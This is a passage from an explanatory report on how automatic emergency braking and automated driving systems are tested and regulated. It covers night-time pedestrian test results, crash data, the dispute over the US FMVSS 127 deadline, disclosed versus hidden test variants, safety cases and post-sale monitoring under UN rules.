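| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy wearing reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. The CR-V had earned the second-highest IIHS rating for braking at night. The strips do not explain the whole gap between that rating and the study's results, because even for the all-black dummy on the unlit track, the CR-V lost only 40% of its speed with high beams and none with low beams. The rating tests and the study may have differed in more than clothing.

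The results also show that one test poorly predicts the results of similar tests. The CR-V did better for a white dummy at 10 lux than at 20 lux, so more light does not always help. The reflective jacket helped the CX-5 on the unlit track, but at 20 lux the car did worse with the jacket than with black clothes. A cluster called "adult crossing at night" would contain all these runs, but no single run could represent the others.

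Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the recognition software too brittle. Tests of three models at one speed cannot show how common the weakness is, but AAA, the American motoring association, also found it in newer cars. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests of four models from 2024 and 2025 in a similar crossing at 40 km/h. With the dummy in its standard clothes, the cars avoided it in 60% of the night runs, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests. With the dummy in high-visibility clothing, they avoided it in 95% of the day runs. At night, the same clothing helped some cars, while others no longer detected the dummy at all.

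### What happens in real crashes

Crash records include situations that no test list contains, as long as enough cars have the system. In the United States, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study by carmakers and NHTSA that matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

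That is a large benefit, much larger than the pledge's wording would suggest, so makers evidently built systems that did more than it required. But about half of these crashes still happened, and the totals do not show in which situations the systems failed. Police reports also contain almost nothing about needless braking, because there is no crash to report unless the braking car is hit.

AEB's effect on pedestrian crashes depends heavily on the light. IIHS research found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes with AEB overall but a negligible effect on dark roads. AAA cites an estimate that 77% of the 7,318 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night. If AEB prevented half of the daytime deaths and none of the others, it would prevent fewer than 12% of the total.

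These crash figures come from older cars, and AAA's comparison suggests that newer ones perform better in the dark. IIHS says that makers are working on the problem because its ratings now emphasise performance at night. Leaving a situation out of the tests can therefore delay improvements, and adding it can speed them up.

### The quarrel over the US standard

The US standard covers pedestrians at night, and carmakers are resisting its requirements. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the carmakers' association sued in January 2025 and that the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025. The association's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

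To support its proposal to move the deadline to 2031, NHTSA says that 2025 models still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 it had cited four 2023 models that almost always avoided the pedestrian dummies. Both findings can be right because the standard allows no contact. A car that avoids the target in 99% of runs has an 82% chance of passing all 20 collision variants if each is run once, and a 13% chance if each is run at ten speeds.

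*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Whether the group is right depends partly on how often cars tuned to meet the standard would brake when there is no danger. The standard's tests cannot show this because they include only two harmless situations. The data on false activations that the agency has requested could show it, but manufacturers hold most of the data.

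### Should makers know the tests in advance?

Tests known in advance have advantages. Buyers can compare two cars that faced the same dummy at the same speed, and a maker can repeat a failed test to find the fault. Makers also insist on knowing the procedure. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed its new ratings by a year after an industry group complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures.

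The objection is that makers can tune a system to the tests, a problem that Hamlet and Taylor describe for software. This can happen without cheating, because a team that fixes every failure in the tests may have no time for untested situations. The results with reflective strips are consistent with such tuning but do not prove it, because clothing with these strips may simply be hard for cameras to recognise.

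Testers can publish the situations but hide the exact values, as the US standard does with speed. This works only for the values that vary, so testing at many different speeds would not reveal that the CR-V overlooks reflective strips.

Euro NCAP has also used makers' own predictions to rate car-to-car braking. The maker predicts the result for every point on a grid of speeds and positions, Euro NCAP tests a random sample, and the score falls if the measured results are worse than the predictions. If a maker claims 100 passes and ten of them are wrong, ten random tests have a 67% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The maker has to know its own system well, and the tester gets information about 100 points from ten tests.

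Undisclosed variants are harder to prepare for, since the maker doesn't know what will change. But the results depend partly on luck. A system that fails in 10% of the possible variants still has a 35% chance of passing ten random ones, so two equally good cars may get different ratings. An authority could reduce this unfairness by drawing one secret set each year, using it for every car, and publishing it afterwards. Makers could then check their results, but they could not prepare for the next set.

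Virtual tests can cover many more variants, with a few track tests as a check, and Sander and Lubbe recommend something close to this. The authority must trust the simulator, and ISO/PAS 34506 now gives a method for assessing one. But a simulator whose camera model treats reflective strips like ordinary cloth would predict the same braking for both. In track tests at 20 lux, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for a dummy in plain black clothes but did not slow down for one wearing reflective strips.

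### Auditing the maker and watching the cars

Rules for automated driving have moved away from fixed lists of tests. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted its first rules for cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle rules. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the negotiations described the drafts as relying less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the maker's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of cars in use.

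Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The maker has to support it with evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests. China also adopted a mandatory standard for automated driving in 2026, which combines the same three kinds of test with an audit of the maker.

With a safety case, a maker cannot dismiss a question about roadworkers' clothing because the list doesn't mention it. The assessor can ask how the maker looked for situations it had not thought of, and what it did with those it found. But the outcome depends on the assessor's skill and on what the maker discloses. Two authorities could disagree about the same argument, and buyers can't compare safety cases the way they can compare stopping distances. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems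 Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

All these rules leave some situations untested at the time of sale. They differ in whether anyone has to look for failures afterwards:

| Rule | Evidence before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| US standard for AEB | Track tests | No duty in the standard to report how the system performs |
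| UN Regulation No. 152 (AEB) | Track tests and a check for false reactions | National authorities follow up complaints |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (steering and speed, supervised) | Physical tests and requirements for safety management | Makers report safety-critical occurrences and send periodic reports |
| UN rules for automated driving | Simulation, track and road tests, safety case, audit | Makers monitor the cars and report throughout their life |

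Customers together drive so many kilometres that monitoring can detect even rare faults. With 100,000 cars that each cover 15,000 km a year, a rate of one false activation per million kilometres would produce about four a day, so the maker could see within weeks whether a software update had doubled the rate. Regulation No. 171 requires makers to identify their software versions, so an authority can tell which version a car was running.

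Reporting duties are strictest where the system does most of the driving. That makes sense for missed hazards, since a supervising driver may still catch them. But the boundary between driver assistance and automated driving is moving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when negotiators sent a draft extension of Regulation No. 171 for a vote in June 2026, Norway's delegate worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

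The case for monitoring is at least as strong for needless braking by AEB, because track tests are unlikely to detect such a rare fault. The authority learned of the hundreds of complaints in France only because drivers wrote in. A reporting duty would help only if it included hard braking without a collision, because most false activations don't end in a crash.
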